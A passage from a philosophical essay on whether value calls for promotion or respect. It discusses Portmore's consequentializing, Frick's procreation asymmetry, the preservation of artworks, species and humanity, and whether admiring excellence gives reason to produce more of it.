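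Even if friendship depends on these other values, I might be surer that betraying Tom would show a failure to appreciate him than I am of any general theory about value, and I could use that judgement to test the theory. Still, Hurka has shown that Scanlon's example proves less by itself than it seemed to. It needs support from a case in which the thing that calls for respect isn't an attitude to something else, and the obvious candidate is a person.

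### Ranking the worlds one has reason to want

Douglas Portmore defends an outcome-centred view of reasons without the teleological view of value. In *The teleological conception of practical reasons* (2011), he argues that a person has most reason to bring about the possible world that, among those open to her, she has most reason to want. A possible world here is a complete way things could go.

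Portmore explains in *Précis*, a summary of his book *Commonsense Consequentialism*, that he used to accept utilitarianism. He gave it up because it would require him to sacrifice his child's life for the smallest gain in the overall good, and he couldn't believe he had enough reason to do so. But he still found it compelling that how we ought to act depends on how we ought to want the world to go. He derives a form of consequentialism from this idea and the claim that people always have decisive reason to do what morality requires.

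Portmore imagines that he can either save his own daughter or ensure that a stranger saves the stranger's daughter, who is slightly more gifted. The world is slightly better if the stranger's daughter lives. Yet Portmore has more reason to want his own daughter to live, and he would be open to moral criticism if he didn't want this more. He therefore ought to save her. The stranger has more reason to want the other girl to live, so on Portmore's theory different people may have different goals.

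This also allows for constraints. I may have more reason to want a world in which I don't murder anyone than a world in which I murder one person to stop several others from each committing a murder. If my murder would prevent enough others, I have more reason to want the world in which I commit it. Portmore counts this as an advantage, because many people believe that constraints have such thresholds, and he thinks non-consequentialists find them much harder to explain.

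Philosophers call the wider strategy "consequentializing". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentializing* defines act-consequentialism broadly, as the view that an act is right ultimately because no available alternative has a higher-ranked outcome. This definition leaves open how to rank outcomes, so one can build another theory's verdicts about right and wrong into the ranking. *Consequentializing and Its Consequences* gives the example of an absolute ban on lying, which becomes, roughly, an instruction to each person to assign infinite disvalue to her own lies. By the same method, a promoter could place any world in which I disrespect someone very low in my ranking.

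This is far from Moore's view, since Portmore's parent cares very much which father gets his daughter back. Portmore also allows that people, animals and things are the fundamental bearers of intrinsic value, and that the appropriate response to a rational person is respect. So he claims only that respect for people guides our actions through our reasons to want certain outcomes, and he doesn't defend the teleological view of value.

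### Going for a run

Paul Hurley thinks that Portmore has given up the best support for his theory. In *Comments on Douglas Portmore's Commonsense Consequentialism*, Hurley notes that philosophers have usually defended the outcome-centred view of reasons by saying that only states of affairs have value. But once people have value and merit respect, it seems natural to say that I should want my promise to you kept because I have reason to keep it. Portmore instead explains my reason to keep the promise by the fact that I should want it kept.

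According to Hurley, the case for reversing it also assumes that every action aims at making the world go a certain way and that every desire is a desire for some state of affairs to obtain. Anyone who doubts that all reasons are reasons to bring about outcomes will doubt these assumptions on the same grounds, so they can't be used to persuade such a person. Hurley's *Exiting the Consequentialist Circle* presents this pattern as more general, with outcome-centred theories of morality and of value supporting one another.

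Hurley argues in *New Consequentialism and the New Doing-Allowing Distinction* (2018) that having reason to do something can differ from having reason to bring it about that one does it. I may have reason to go for a run. If I also have reason to bring it about that I run, the most effective method might be to have myself hypnotised, which would bypass my reasons for running. I may have reasons of mutual respect not to lie to you but a selfish reason to bring it about that I lie, say by having a few drinks first. A weak-willed person who has made a promise may give her car keys to a neighbour so that she can't drive off and break it. She has reason to take this precaution because she already has reason to keep the promise.

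One defence of the outcome-centred view is that our beliefs should fit the world, while we aim to make the world fit our desires, so what we desire must be a state of the world. Hurley prefers to read Elizabeth Anscombe as contrasting belief with intention. If I think that you bought asparagus and you didn't, the mistake is in my belief, but if I intend to buy asparagus and come home with leeks, the mistake is in what I did. The object of an intention is an action, so this contrast doesn't support the claim that we always act to bring about a state of affairs.

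None of this refutes Portmore, and Hurley says it moves the argument into the philosophy of mind. Hurley's later book has a similarly limited aim. Cummiskey (2026), in *Paul Hurley, Against the Tyranny of Outcomes*, expected an argument against consequentialism but found replies to a connected set of arguments for it.

Portmore answers that his theory doesn't depend on any view about what actions aim at. It requires only that if I run, the actual world will be one in which I run. He argues that reasons to act and reasons to want always match, and that we should ask what explains the match. If one savings account pays 1% a year and another pays 2%, I have more reason to choose the second, and it seems obvious that this is because I have more reason to want the outcome in which I earn 2%. He sees no clear counterexample to explaining every reason to act in this way, and he thinks a single explanation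 is better than two.

He applies it to promises too. People have value, so I have reason to want my promises to them kept, and therefore reason to keep them. This doesn't sound backwards to him. He thinks it also explains why I may break one of my promises when that is the only way to keep two others that are equally important.

The savings accounts example shows that some reasons to act depend on reasons to want an outcome, but not that all do, and a single explanation is an advantage only if the cases are all of one kind. Portmore admits that he has no decisive argument against the possibility that some third fact explains both what I should do and what I should want. He rejects two candidates for this fact: that one world is better than the other, and that it is better for me. Anderson's theory suggests another candidate, which he doesn't consider. My daughter merits my love, and this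 explains both why I should save her and why I should want her to live. If so, we don't need the ranking of worlds to explain why I should save her.

### One insult to prevent five

Appealing to respect raises its own difficulty. Suppose Viktor's nurse learns that five colleagues are each about to mock a different patient. If she mocks Viktor within the ward manager's hearing, the appalled manager will call everyone into her office at once, and the other five patients will be spared. Mocking patients is bad because it is disrespectful, so why shouldn't the nurse do it once to prevent it from happening five times?

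The nurse might reply that her own disrespect counts for more, from her point of view, than other people's. A consequentializer would usually reproduce her refusal this way. But suppose that on a different night she is at the end of a double shift and knows that she'll soon lose her temper and mock five patients unless the manager sends her home. The manager will do so only if she mocks Viktor now. If her goal is to minimize her own disrespect, she should mock him. Portmore takes a similar view of the three promises, where it is plausible, but Viktor could fairly ask why he should be mocked to prevent what she might do to somebody else.

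A consequentializer can respond by making the ranking relative to time as well, so that what the nurse does now counts for more than what she will do later. Consequentializers can seemingly reach any verdict if they may keep adjusting the ranking. But the adjustments make it harder to believe that the nurse first sees how she ought to want the night to go and then concludes that she mustn't mock Viktor.

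A defender of respect can answer without giving the nurse's own acts extra weight. On Anderson's view, an act of disrespect is bad because of the person who suffers it, so the nurse ought to care about Viktor and the other patients, not about the number of insults in the hospital that night. Respect for the other five gives her reason to warn them, argue with her colleagues and complain to the manager, but mocking Viktor still wouldn't be a way of respecting anyone.

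Someone who thinks value is only to be promoted can fairly reply that the five patients matter too, and that there are more of them. Raz finds it hard to deny that numbers count. The defender of respect must therefore also claim that the reason not to treat someone as worthless is stronger than the reason to stop others from doing so. The respect-based view that Hurka describes includes such a priority but doesn't explain it.

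Frances Kamm, who defends constraints, proposes to explain them by people's status. If the nurse were permitted to mock Viktor for the sake of the other five, each of the six would be someone whom others may treat this way whenever it lowers the total. If she isn't permitted to, all six have a kind of inviolability, including the five who end up being mocked. By refusing, she acknowledges a status they already have rather than producing it, and respect at Raz's first stage requires this acknowledgment.

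Promoters can reply that if it were permissible to mock one patient to spare five, everyone would have a different status. Each person would be important enough that others would be permitted to protect her by treating someone else in a way that is ordinarily wrong. One can't choose between the two statuses by asking which is better to have, since that would treat status as another good to promote. Kamm's proposal clarifies what a constraint implies about people, but it won't persuade someone who starts from the view that respect means protecting people as effectively as possible.

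The constraint needn't be absolute. If mocking Viktor once would spare every patient in the country years of cruelty, most of us would think the nurse may do it, though she would owe him an apology. Defenders of respect can say that her reason not to mock him is strong but pro tanto. They then have to say roughly when other reasons outweigh it. Portmore has to do the same, since his theory allows a threshold but doesn't say where it lies.

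### Views between the two

Some philosophers doubt that promoters and their critics are talking about the same thing. Bradley (2006), in *Two Concepts of Intrinsic Value*, contrasts "Mooreans", who think that states of affairs such as someone's being pleased have intrinsic value, with "Kantians", who think that people and other concrete things have it. He argues that the two groups are using different concepts rather than disagreeing about one. Moore's concept is useful for comparing outcomes, and the Kantian concept for deciding how to treat someone. If that's right, Moore could be correct that we should promote what has value in his sense, and Raz that we should respect what has value in the Kantian sense.

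This removes some of the disagreement about what the word "value" applies to. But Nadia still has to decide whether to tell the story, and distinguishing the two concepts doesn't help her weigh the guests' good evening against what she owes Tom. It also doesn't settle Anderson's claim that most states of affairs matter only because people do, which becomes a claim about which kind of value explains the other.

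Kiesewetter makes a different distinction, between basing reasons on value and basing them on promotion. Some philosophers who base all reasons on the value of the act add that this value must lie in what the act promotes. Roger Crisp, for instance, holds that we can't have reason to do something that benefits no one. But the value might also lie in the act itself. If I go hiking with my friends, my reason may be the value of spending time with them in this way, even if the hike doesn't increase the amount of friendship in the world.

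Raz denies that value is only to be promoted. Someone who holds that view could answer that the hike brings about a good state of affairs, the one in which my friends and I hike together. Hurley questions this redescription. It is always available, but if "promoting" covers everything anyone does well, the claim that we should promote value no longer distinguishes Moore's view from Raz's.

Kiesewetter himself rejects value-based theories of this direct kind. He argues that they can't account for promises like the one about the shoelaces, reasons to obey an authority, or reasons to respect other people's property. If he is right about property, then even some of what we call respect doesn't derive from the value of the respectful act.

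In *Agent-Relative Reasons as Second-Order Value Responses*, Jörg Löschke (2020) tries to keep all value agent-neutral and still explain why people have special reasons concerning their own friends, promises and projects. Löschke proposes that a person who acts on such a reason responds to the value of her own response to something valuable. Tom's welfare, for example, is good from every point of view. Nadia's loyal concern for him is an appropriate response to his welfare and is also good from every point of view. When she keeps his secret, she responds appropriately to the value of her own concern, which everyone can recognise but only she can respond to as hers.

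Löschke's view closely resembles Hurka's, since both treat a good attitude as a further good. Hurka explains Nadia's partiality by claiming that Tom's happiness is worth more from her point of view. Löschke doesn't need that claim, because the relativity lies in whose response Nadia is responding to.

That explanation works only if the appropriate response to one's own concern is something other than increasing the amount of such concern in the world. Otherwise Nadia should betray Tom whenever doing so would lead two other people to care about their friends as she cares about him. So Löschke's proposal can help reconcile deontology with the idea that value comes first, as he hopes, but not for someone who thinks value is only to be promoted. Hurka's charge of self-indulgence against Scanlon could also be brought against this proposal. Löschke can avoid it if the proposal explains why Nadia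 has her reason, rather than describing what she thinks about at dinner.

### Verdicts and explanations

The dispute with a strict promoter like Moore is clearly about what to do. If all value is agent-neutral and there are no constraints, Nadia should tell the story whenever the new friendships are worth more than what Tom loses, Maria should leave her brother's kitchen half painted, and the nurse should mock Viktor. Moore's rules of thumb would make some of these conclusions harder to see, but they would still follow from his view.

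If a view on which value is only to be promoted allows for agent-relative value and independent constraints, there is much less to disagree about. Portmore claims that every remotely plausible non-consequentialist theory has a consequentialist counterpart that gives the same verdicts in every possible case. If so, no example could show that Scanlon is right and every outcome-centred theory is wrong, because some outcome-centred theory would always give the same verdict as his.

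But it is easy to construct a consequentialist theory that gives the same verdicts as a non-consequentialist one. Portmore himself describes a theory he calls "Kantsequentialism", which ranks one outcome above another just when Kant's test would forbid the act that leads to the lower one. He dismisses it as Kant's theory in different words. This is why Hurley requires a consequentialized theory to be a substantive form of consequentialism as well as to give the right verdicts. Hurley's *Consequentializing and Deontologizing* also argues that non-consequentialists can restate consequentialist theories in their own terms, so the existence of a translation doesn't favour either side.

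Portmore has to show that we can judge what to want without first judging what to do, or his ranking is only a restatement. He has a good example. If Pablo can save either my child or another man's two children, he ought to save the two, but I ought to hope that he saves mine. I also ought to want my wife to remember our anniversary without my reminding her. Nobody could derive this from a duty I have to bring it about, since it is logically impossible for me to cause her to remember without my causing it.

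These cases show that some judgements about what to want are independent of judgements about what to do. But they concern other people's actions, and the question about respect concerns one's own. When the nurse considers mocking Viktor, any view she has about how she wants the evening to go seems to already include the thought that she mustn't treat him like that.

The two explanations can also lead to different verdicts in a case that nobody has judged yet. A consequentializer who ranks worlds to match our existing judgements has none to match here, so he must ask which world we have most reason to want. Someone who begins with people and things will first ask whether the case involves anyone or anything to respect.

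## When does something's value give a reason to bring it into existence?

When people decide whether to have a child or write a novel, there is no child or novel yet for them to respect. This makes little difference to a promoter, who thinks a thing's value counts in favour of creating it in the same way as it counts in favour of keeping it. Someone who puts respect first needs a different explanation of why anyone should create anything. They can't just deny that such reasons exist. Scanlon thinks people have reason to make new friends and to pay for more research, and Raz thinks making things is one way of engaging with value.

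### A million bowls

Greta, a potter, makes bowls because she enjoys it, because her neighbours need something to eat from, and because she wants to know whether a certain green glaze will hold. A factory owner offers to produce a million bowls as good as hers and keep them in a warehouse for ever if she gives up pottery. If her reason for making bowls were that the world is better with more good bowls in it, she ought to accept. But accepting would serve none of her reasons, since she would lose the enjoyment of making bowls, nobody would eat from the ones in the warehouse, and she would never find out about the glaze.

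Greta has several reasons to create bowls, and each depends on someone who makes bowls, uses them or is curious about them. Some of these reasons also stop applying. Once the neighbours have enough bowls, their need gives her no reason to make more. Similarly, a man without friends has reason to find some, but not to find as many as he can.

A careful promoter would also turn the offer down. On the teleological view, the good to be promoted is people eating from the bowls with pleasure, and nobody eats from a bowl in a warehouse. Greta could bring about more of this good by making bowls for people who lack them or, if everyone already has one, by helping to bring more people into the world who would enjoy having one. The promoter has to count both as ways of doing the same thing. For Greta, though, her neighbours' need is a reason to make bowls and gives her no reason to bring more people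 into existence.

### Dworkin on Tintoretto

We do seem to want more of some goods without limit. In *Life's Dominion* (1993), a book about abortion and euthanasia, the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin calls them incrementally valuable. Many people think of knowledge this way and want us to know more, however much we already know. Dworkin contrasts such goods with what is sacred or inviolable. The value of an inviolable thing gives us reason not to destroy it once it exists, but no reason to want more things like it. He doesn't wish that Tintoretto had painted more pictures, but he would be appalled if someone deliberately destroyed one. He thinks most of us feel much the same about species. Few people want scientists to engineer new kinds of bird, but many think it terrible when human beings wipe out an existing one.

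An admirer of Tintoretto may reply that she would love more of his paintings to exist. Dworkin's contrast can still hold if our horror at a painting's destruction is out of proportion to our disappointment about paintings that never existed. If a vandal burned a Tintoretto, and we also learned that an illness had once kept the painter from starting another picture just as good, hardly anyone would think the two losses equally bad.

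Dworkin explains the difference by the history of the things involved. A painting embodies its maker's effort, a species embodies a long natural process, and a human life embodies both. Someone who destroys one of these things wastes what went into it. If a painting never exists, nothing has gone into it, so nothing is wasted.

The legal scholar Richard Stith accepts that we treat existing and possible lives very differently, but he rejects this explanation. In *The Priority of Respect* (2004), he observes that many parents want no more children but would never consider killing one they already had. They also think it at least as wrong to kill a newborn baby as to kill an adult, although much less has gone into the baby's life. Stith finds a similar asymmetry near the end of life. A man may decline to spend $10,000 on an operation that would save his life, and still refuse to kill himself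 to save his family $10,000 in estate tax. If all that mattered was whether more life was worth the money, he should treat the two choices alike. Dworkin could reply that the man is inconsistent, but so many people share the man's attitude that a theory of the value of life ought at least to make sense of it.

### People as ends that already exist

Kant thought of a rational being as an end that already exists, and Velleman's *Beyond Price* explains how anything could be an end in this sense. If I am saving money to build a house, the house is my end because I want to bring it about. Viktor, the lonely hospital patient, can't be his nurse's end in that way, because he already exists. But his pain is worth relieving for his sake, and Velleman thinks a person is an end because some things are worth caring about out of concern for him. On this reading of Kant, we should value a person "given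 that it exists" and not as something to bring into existence.

Velleman then asks how everyone can deserve to be treasured as special, which would be impossible if being special meant being better than other people. He answers that loving someone means attending to her alone and refusing to compare her with anybody else, and everyone can deserve such attention. Stith describes a similar attitude among parents of children with mental disabilities. After he gave a talk to a group of them and spoke sympathetically of the "burdens" of raising such children, several told him that they didn't think of them as burdens, just as their children. He realised that these parents were not choosing between their children and some alternative.

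A couple deciding whether to conceive does face alternatives, but nobody exists yet whom the comparison could slight. If the value of people calls for attention to a particular person, it can't call for such attention to someone who is merely possible. This explains how a person's value can be very great without giving anyone a reason to produce more people. There could still be some other reason to want there to be people, and Velleman doesn't try to rule that out in his essay, which is mainly about love and suicide.

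Stith goes further and argues that we shouldn't speak of the value of persons at all, because this makes them look replaceable. To value something, he thinks, is to be willing to exchange it for something equally good or better. Suppose a collector values Mexican gold coins infinitely, so that he would give up anything else to have one. He would still send a scratched coin back to the mint in exchange for a perfect one. If we valued babies this way, however highly, we would have no objection to replacing a sick baby with a healthy one.

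Placing a higher value on life doesn't solve the problem. If a life is worth more than any amount of anything else, two lives are still worth more than one, so starving people in a lifeboat should kill and eat one of their companions to save the rest. If instead one life is worth as much as any number of lives, nothing is lost when someone kills fifty people to save one. Saying that every person is unique isn't enough either. We don't know what is unique about a stranger, so we can value her uniqueness only as something that all people have. And if a woman had several sisters exactly like her, we would be no more willing to kill her to save them.

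In Stith's view, respect avoids these results because it is a response to something that already exists. I can respect the museum at the end of my street even if I campaigned against building it and don't want another one.

The argument is good against the teleological view, but it depends on using "value" as teleologists do. Anderson can say that people have value that calls for love and respect, neither of which would let us trade one person for another. Stith says he has little objection to people who prefer other words. He also uses "respect" more narrowly than Raz does. He thinks it makes no sense to respect diamonds, because they don't do anything, and presumably he would say the same of the novel that Elena found in her aunt's flat. But whatever we call her attitude, she can have a reason not to throw the manuscript away without having a reason to want more novels like it.

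### Making people happy and making happy people

If a person's value gives us no reason to create her, perhaps the happiness she would enjoy does. Johann Frick, a philosopher who wrote his dissertation under Scanlon and Kamm, denies this. Frick (2014), in *'Making People Happy, Not Making Happy People'*, defends a pair of claims known as the Procreation Asymmetry:

- If a future person's life would foreseeably not be worth living, this is a strong moral reason not to create her.
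- If her life would foreseeably be worth living, this alone is no moral reason to create her.

Many people find both claims obvious, and public policy seems to assume the second. Frick borrows an example from John Broome, who long argued against the asymmetry but admits he still finds it intuitive. When we judge how much good a safer road would do, we count the people it would save but ignore the descendants they would go on to have, whose total well-being would usually be far greater.

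According to Frick, philosophers have found the asymmetry hard to defend because they think of well-being as something to promote. If it is, there is no deep difference between making existing people better off and creating new people who are well off, since both add to the total. He calls this step the Transfer Thesis and argues that it is absurd when applied to other values. We have reason to treat one another justly, but no reason to create more people so that they can treat one another justly. If we did, even a perfectly just society would always have reason to create more people.

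Frick's closest comparison is with promises. I have a reason not to make a promise I won't be able to keep, but being able to keep a promise gives me no reason to make it. Maria, who promised to help paint her brother's kitchen, wouldn't have done better by also promising him that she would eat lunch. Her reason to keep a promise depends on there being someone she made it to. Frick thinks our reasons to benefit people similarly depend on those people existing, and he calls such reasons bearer-dependent. Like Anderson, he holds that well-being matters because people matter, and not the other way round.

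The reason against creating a miserable child needs further explanation, because that child doesn't exist yet either. Frick's explanation is that we have reason to make sure that, *if* we create someone, her life is worth living. We can comply by creating nobody or by creating someone whose life is worth living, so this reason counts against having the miserable child but doesn't favour having a happy child over having none.

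In *Conditional reasons and the procreation asymmetry*, Frick (2020) offers the same approach as a solution to Derek Parfit's non-identity problem. Suppose a woman can conceive now and have a child whose life will be hard but worth living, or wait and have a different child whose life will go much better. It seems she should wait. Some philosophers explain why she needn't have a child at all by saying that only the well-being of people who already exist, or who will exist whatever she does, gives her reasons. But neither child is such a person, so these philosophers can't explain why she should wait. Frick, who doesn't restrict whose well-being matters, says that if she is going to have a child, she has reason to choose the one whose life would go better.

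Bykvist and Campbell (2025), in *Frick's Defence of the Procreation Asymmetry*, consider this more plausible than earlier defences, though they are critical of it. They note that it needs two rules of inference as well as the conditional reason, which is only a reason to avoid the combination of creating someone and her life not being worth living. If a particular child's life is bound to be miserable, we need a rule that lets us infer a reason not to create her. But we must not accept a similar rule that would let us infer a reason to create a happy child, who also satisfies the condition.

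In *Against Conditional Beneficence*, Chappell objects that Frick confuses two ideas. The first is that we should care about well-being for the sake of the individuals who have it. The second is that our reasons to provide it depend on those individuals' existing. A couple might accept only the first. They could say they want a daughter partly for her sake, so that she can have the good life they can give her, and they need not be thinking of any total. This seems right, and it means that Frick can't derive the asymmetry merely from the claim that people matter more than totals.

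He then has to rely more on the imperfect comparison with promises. When Maria keeps a promise, she does what she owes because she made it. But a good life is also good for the person who lives it, so it does more than settle a debt that began at birth. Frick mentions a weaker version of the asymmetry, on which we have some reason to create happy people, but a much weaker one than our reason to give similar benefits to people who exist. This may be the safer view, and it is all that someone like Scanlon needs in order to say that the value of human life calls mainly for respect.

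### Keeping a kind going

We might have a reason to prevent human extinction even if happy lives gave us no reason to create people and everyone alive agreed to let humanity die out. Frick (2017), in *On the survival of humanity*, considers the idea that humanity itself has final value, and that the appropriate response is to try to sustain it. Mogensen, in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, contrasts this conserving attitude with the view that extinction would be especially terrible because so many flourishing lives would never be lived. The two views can have different implications for population size. Someone who wants as many flourishing lives as possible should prefer a future population of ten billion to one of a billion, if people would be equally well off, but someone who just wants humanity to continue can be content with either.

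Preserving something valuable sometimes requires creating something new. A museum can preserve a painting by keeping it dry, but humanity can't continue unless people have children. Similarly, if a zoo protected the last twelve antelopes of a species from every danger but never let them breed, it would preserve each antelope and lose the species. Preserving and creating therefore aren't separate groups of acts, since the birth of a new antelope also helps preserve its species.

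This brings Frick closer to the teleological view than his argument about procreation does, since the teleological view also gives us reason to keep good things in existence. But the value of humanity gives us reason to keep this humanity going, and it doesn't follow that we should found a second one somewhere else. It also doesn't follow that any particular couple must have a child, because humanity can easily survive without their help.

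Parents who have a child to keep humanity going can still love her for herself once she is born, just as people can who have children out of loneliness or to please their own parents. Someone might object that such a child would be a means to something else, and that would be a serious complaint if her parents went on treating her as a contribution to the species.

It is less clear what humanity is. *‘Humanity’*, a paper that discusses Frick's view, argues that most people, when pressed, seem to think of it as a kind of corporate entity, independent of its parts, rather than just all the human beings who are alive. A football club is similar, since it can outlast all its current players and supporters. If humanity is like this, part of its value might lie in what people hand down, such as their languages and songs, and having children wouldn't be enough to preserve it.

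Toby Handfield doubts that there will always be an impartial reason to preserve the species. He argues that any impartial reasons will probably end up favouring extinction, and that the main reasons to delay it will come from the attachments and projects of the last few generations. On his view, the last people would keep humanity going because it was theirs, much as Paulo might publish his aunt's novel. They would still have a reason to create new people, but an impartial outsider would not share it.

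Respecting other species usually begins with not destroying them. *Respect for Nature, Respect for Persons, Respect for Value* (2022) takes up David Wiggins's idea that someone who respects nature will refuse even to consider some courses of action, except in dire need. The article argues that this attitude is continuous with the respect we owe to people and valuable objects. A developer with this attitude wouldn't calculate how many flats would make it worth draining the only marsh where a certain frog lives. She would have no reason to design a new frog, but if the existing species were nearly extinct, she might have reason to help pay for a breeding programme.

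### Why should it matter what already exists?

If a cathedral is worth keeping, it may seem odd that an equally good one should matter less merely because nobody has built it yet.

For people, the answer is fairly simple. I can wrong only those who exist at some time, though they need not exist now. If I kill someone, I wrong her, and if I bury leaking drums of poison in a field, I may wrong the family that lives there in two hundred years. But if I never have a child, there is no child whom I have wronged.

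Nobody can wrong a cathedral, so buildings need a different answer. In *Value Conservatism and Its Challenge to Consequentialism*, Sass looks for one, starting from G. A. Cohen's claim that we should keep some valuable things even when we could replace them with something better. Consequentialists can reply that the old thing's history often makes it more valuable than its replacement, as with the pen Lincoln used to sign the Emancipation Proclamation. Sass therefore needs a case in which history doesn't make the old thing more valuable than its replacement.

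Suppose a town can either keep its cathedral or pull it down to build a theme park. The park would bring in money and give the town's bored children something to do, but it seems that the town should keep the cathedral. Now suppose the town has no cathedral and can build either the park or a new cathedral. Permits for the park will take so long that, by the time the park opens, the new cathedral would be as historically significant as the old one is in the first case. Sass thinks it could be reasonable for this town to choose the park.

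He uses some illustrative numbers to show how both judgements could be correct:

| | Weight of the reason to preserve it | Weight of the reason to create it |
|---|---|---|
| Cathedral | 98 | 90 |
| Theme park | 95 | 95 |

The town with a cathedral should keep it, because its reason to do so (98) is stronger than its reason to build the park (95). The town without one should build the park, because its reason to build a cathedral is only 90. If a thing's value corresponds to the reason to create it, the park is more valuable by five. If value corresponds to the average of the reasons to create the thing and to keep it, the park is still more valuable, by 95 to 94. So the first town has stronger reason to keep the cathedral, even though the park is more valuable on either measure.

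These numbers show that the view is coherent, but not that it is true. A promoter can reject the judgement about the second town, or say that the old cathedral is valuable partly because it exists. Sass replies that it would be strange for existence to add value to cathedrals but not to cinemas. His own explanation is that we owe respect to our cultural heritage, and that tearing down part of it is disrespectful in a way that failing to add to it isn't. Demolishing a war memorial to make room for a theme park would insult the dead, but choosing to build the park and only a small memorial might not.

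Sass limits how far the reason to conserve extends, so that respect doesn't become a defence of whatever already exists. The reason doesn't protect things that are merely useful, so a firm can replace an old office with a better one without much regret. A painter may paint over a good picture to make a great one, though she and her admirers may reasonably be sad about losing the first. A country should amend or replace a constitution that causes constant strife, however much history it has. A historic building may have to make way for a hospital that a town urgently needs. Sass offers no formula for such cases and thinks they ought to be hard to decide.

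Starting from what exists need not favour old buildings, as the hospital example also shows. The patients who need the hospital exist too, as do the children who would enjoy the theme park, and their needs can give us strong reasons for change. A better cathedral that nobody has built has no needs, and we have a reason to build it only if there are people for whom it would be worth building.

### What preservation is for

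In *Engaging with the Past*, Matthes (2013) argues that there is reason to preserve a valuable thing only if, and because, someone can engage with it now or later. He doubts that curators would really respect the *Mona Lisa* if they sealed it in a dark vault three miles underground, where robots kept the air at the right humidity and restored the colours but nobody would ever see it again. It would also be a mistake to varnish a sand mandala that its makers mean to destroy in a ritual.

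A practice is a special case because it exists only while people engage with it. People preserve the tango by dancing it, and when the dancers grow old they have to teach others, much as a species needs new members to survive.

If Matthes is right, Elena's reason to save her aunt's novel depends on whether someone, such as Paulo, might read it. This reverses Raz's order, since he treats respect as more basic than engagement. But it fits his idea that a value has no point unless someone can appreciate it. Cohen disagreed, and was willing to say that a work of art could have value even in a world where nobody could perceive or imagine it.

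Matthes's proposal also makes the difference between preserving and creating harder to explain. If we keep a Tintoretto so that people can look at it, a new painting of equal merit might serve them just as well. Matthes can answer that the old painting connects its viewers with the past, which the new one can't yet do. But he also argues that several historical objects can provide this connection in the same way, so fewer of them are irreplaceable than we tend to think. This suggests the reason to save one Tintoretto among many is weaker than Dworkin's horror would lead us to expect.

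Matthes's view is least convincing about people. He suggests that people are valuable as rational agents and realise this value themselves by thinking and caring about things. If someone can never do so again, he concludes, there is no longer a reason to preserve her. He can point out that other philosophers, including Velleman, also deny that respect for a person always requires keeping her alive. But Matthes's view makes the nurse's reason not to kill Viktor depend on what Viktor can still do with his mind. It seems more natural to say that she owes it to Viktor not to kill him, and that his ability to think helps explain why she can owe him things.

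The balance between the two kinds of reason therefore differs from one kind of thing to another:

| Kind of thing | Reasons to preserve it | Reasons to create one |
|---|---|---|
| Person | Strong, and owed to the person herself, however well or badly her life is going | Weak or none for the sake of the person created; others come from the parents' wish for a child and from humanity's survival |
| Artwork | Pro tanto, and stronger if it is historically significant; doubtful if nobody could ever see it | The artist's interest in making it and other people's in seeing it; optional |
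| Practice | People preserve it by taking part and by teaching newcomers | Whatever would make a new practice worth taking part in; optional |
| Species | Strong reason not to wipe it out, and some reason to breed new members if it is dying out | Little or no reason to design a new species for its own sake |

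## Does admiring excellence give a reason to produce more of it?

So far, most reasons for creating things have come from people who would make, use or enjoy them. Admiration might seem to give another reason. Suppose Daniel, who plays no instrument, hears Sofia play a Bach partita on the violin and is astonished. He may think that if her playing is that good, there ought to be more of it, and more players like her.

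This thought runs together three claims:

- Sofia's playing merits admiration.
- Daniel, who admires it, is moved to do something.
- Daniel has a reason to bring about more playing, or more players, of this quality.

Someone can accept that Sofia's playing merits admiration and reject the other two claims. The woman sitting next to Daniel may judge correctly that Sofia plays superbly without being moved to do anything about it. Even if the playing merits admiration, it doesn't follow that anyone should admire it. In *Honouring and Admiring the Immoral*, Archer and Matheson give the example of fearing a bear. The fear is fitting because the bear is dangerous, but if your fear would startle it into attacking, you have a stronger reason to stay calm.

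Being moved to do something isn't the same as having a reason to do it. Daniel might feel moved to follow Sofia back to her hotel without having a reason to.

A promoter could try to connect the three claims by arguing that admiration moves people to promote what they admire, and that a fitting attitude gives people reason to act as it moves them. This argument depends partly on what admiration moves people to do.

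### Wanting to be like Sofia

Many philosophers think that admirers want to become like the people they admire. Zagzebski (2013), in *Moral exemplars in theory and practice*, outlines exemplarism, an ethical theory that defines basic moral concepts by pointing to exemplars of moral goodness. We pick out these exemplars by admiring them and reflecting on our admiration. Because admiration also motivates people, she thinks the theory can help with moral education.

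According to Archer and Matheson, Zagzebski claims in her later work that admiring someone typically produces a desire to emulate them in the respect one admires. Other desires can defeat this one, and it is likely to arise only when emulation is possible. She restricts the claim to acquired excellences such as courage, and excludes natural talents.

Emulation can increase the amount of a good thing. If Petra admires an honest colleague and becomes honest, there is one more honest person. But Petra wants to be honest herself, and she wouldn't be satisfied if her brother became honest instead, although the number of honest people would be the same. So even if admiration always led to emulation, admirers wouldn't have to care how many excellent people there are.

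Admiration doesn't always lead to emulation, either. John Skorupski, whom Archer and Matheson quote, says he can admire a violinist's ease and grace without wanting to emulate them. Zagzebski could reply that a violinist's grace is partly a natural talent. But Sofia has also practised for thirty years, and Daniel could at least start lessons but doesn't want to.

*Rethinking emulation* (2025) raises a different objection, that admiration is too simple a motive to explain how learners acquire the full range of virtues. They also need practical wisdom. A boy who admires a firefighter's courage has to learn when a risk is worth taking, and he won't learn that from wanting to be like her.

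### Promoting what one admires

In *Admiration and Motivation*, Archer (2019) proposes a broader account, on which admiring something involves being motivated to promote the value one sees in it. Emulating someone is one way to do this. In their book, Archer and Matheson add that the account can also explain why people praise or applaud those they admire.

The strongest challenge to the view that admiration is only a kind of appreciation is that admiration also involves an inclination to act. That inclination explains why Daniel, who will never pick up a violin, claps until his hands hurt and then writes to his sister about Sofia's recordings. If he had judged Sofia's playing excellent but felt no inclination to do anything like this, we might doubt that he admired it.

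But applause doesn't promote good playing in the sense that matters to Moore. Daniel claps after the partita is over, so his clapping doesn't make it better. Archer could say that applause encourages Sofia and other musicians to play well in future, and it often does. But Daniel would clap just as hard at her farewell concert, and he might even clap alone while watching a film of a violinist who died decades ago.

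So the argument for producing more excellence faces a dilemma over what "promoting" means. If it includes praising, protecting and learning from what one admires, Archer's account fits Daniel well but doesn't show that he is moved to produce more violinists. If it means increasing the number of good performances or performers, the account leaves out much of what admirers do. Archer probably intends the broader sense, since he wants to cover people who admire without emulating. A defender of respect can accept most of what he says on that reading.

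Admirers of other things seem to fit the broader sense too. According to Archer and Matheson, philosophers have argued that we can admire natural events, animals and even groups such as the Paris Commune. A woman who admires a thunderstorm over a lake may wake her children to see it, but she needn't want more thunderstorms.

Some failures to act can also make us doubt that someone admires a thing. We would doubt that Daniel admired Sofia's playing if he chatted through the slow movement, or shrugged when a record company proposed to erase her only recording, but not if he never wondered how many other violinists play as well as she does.

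### Michael Jordan and the homeless shelter

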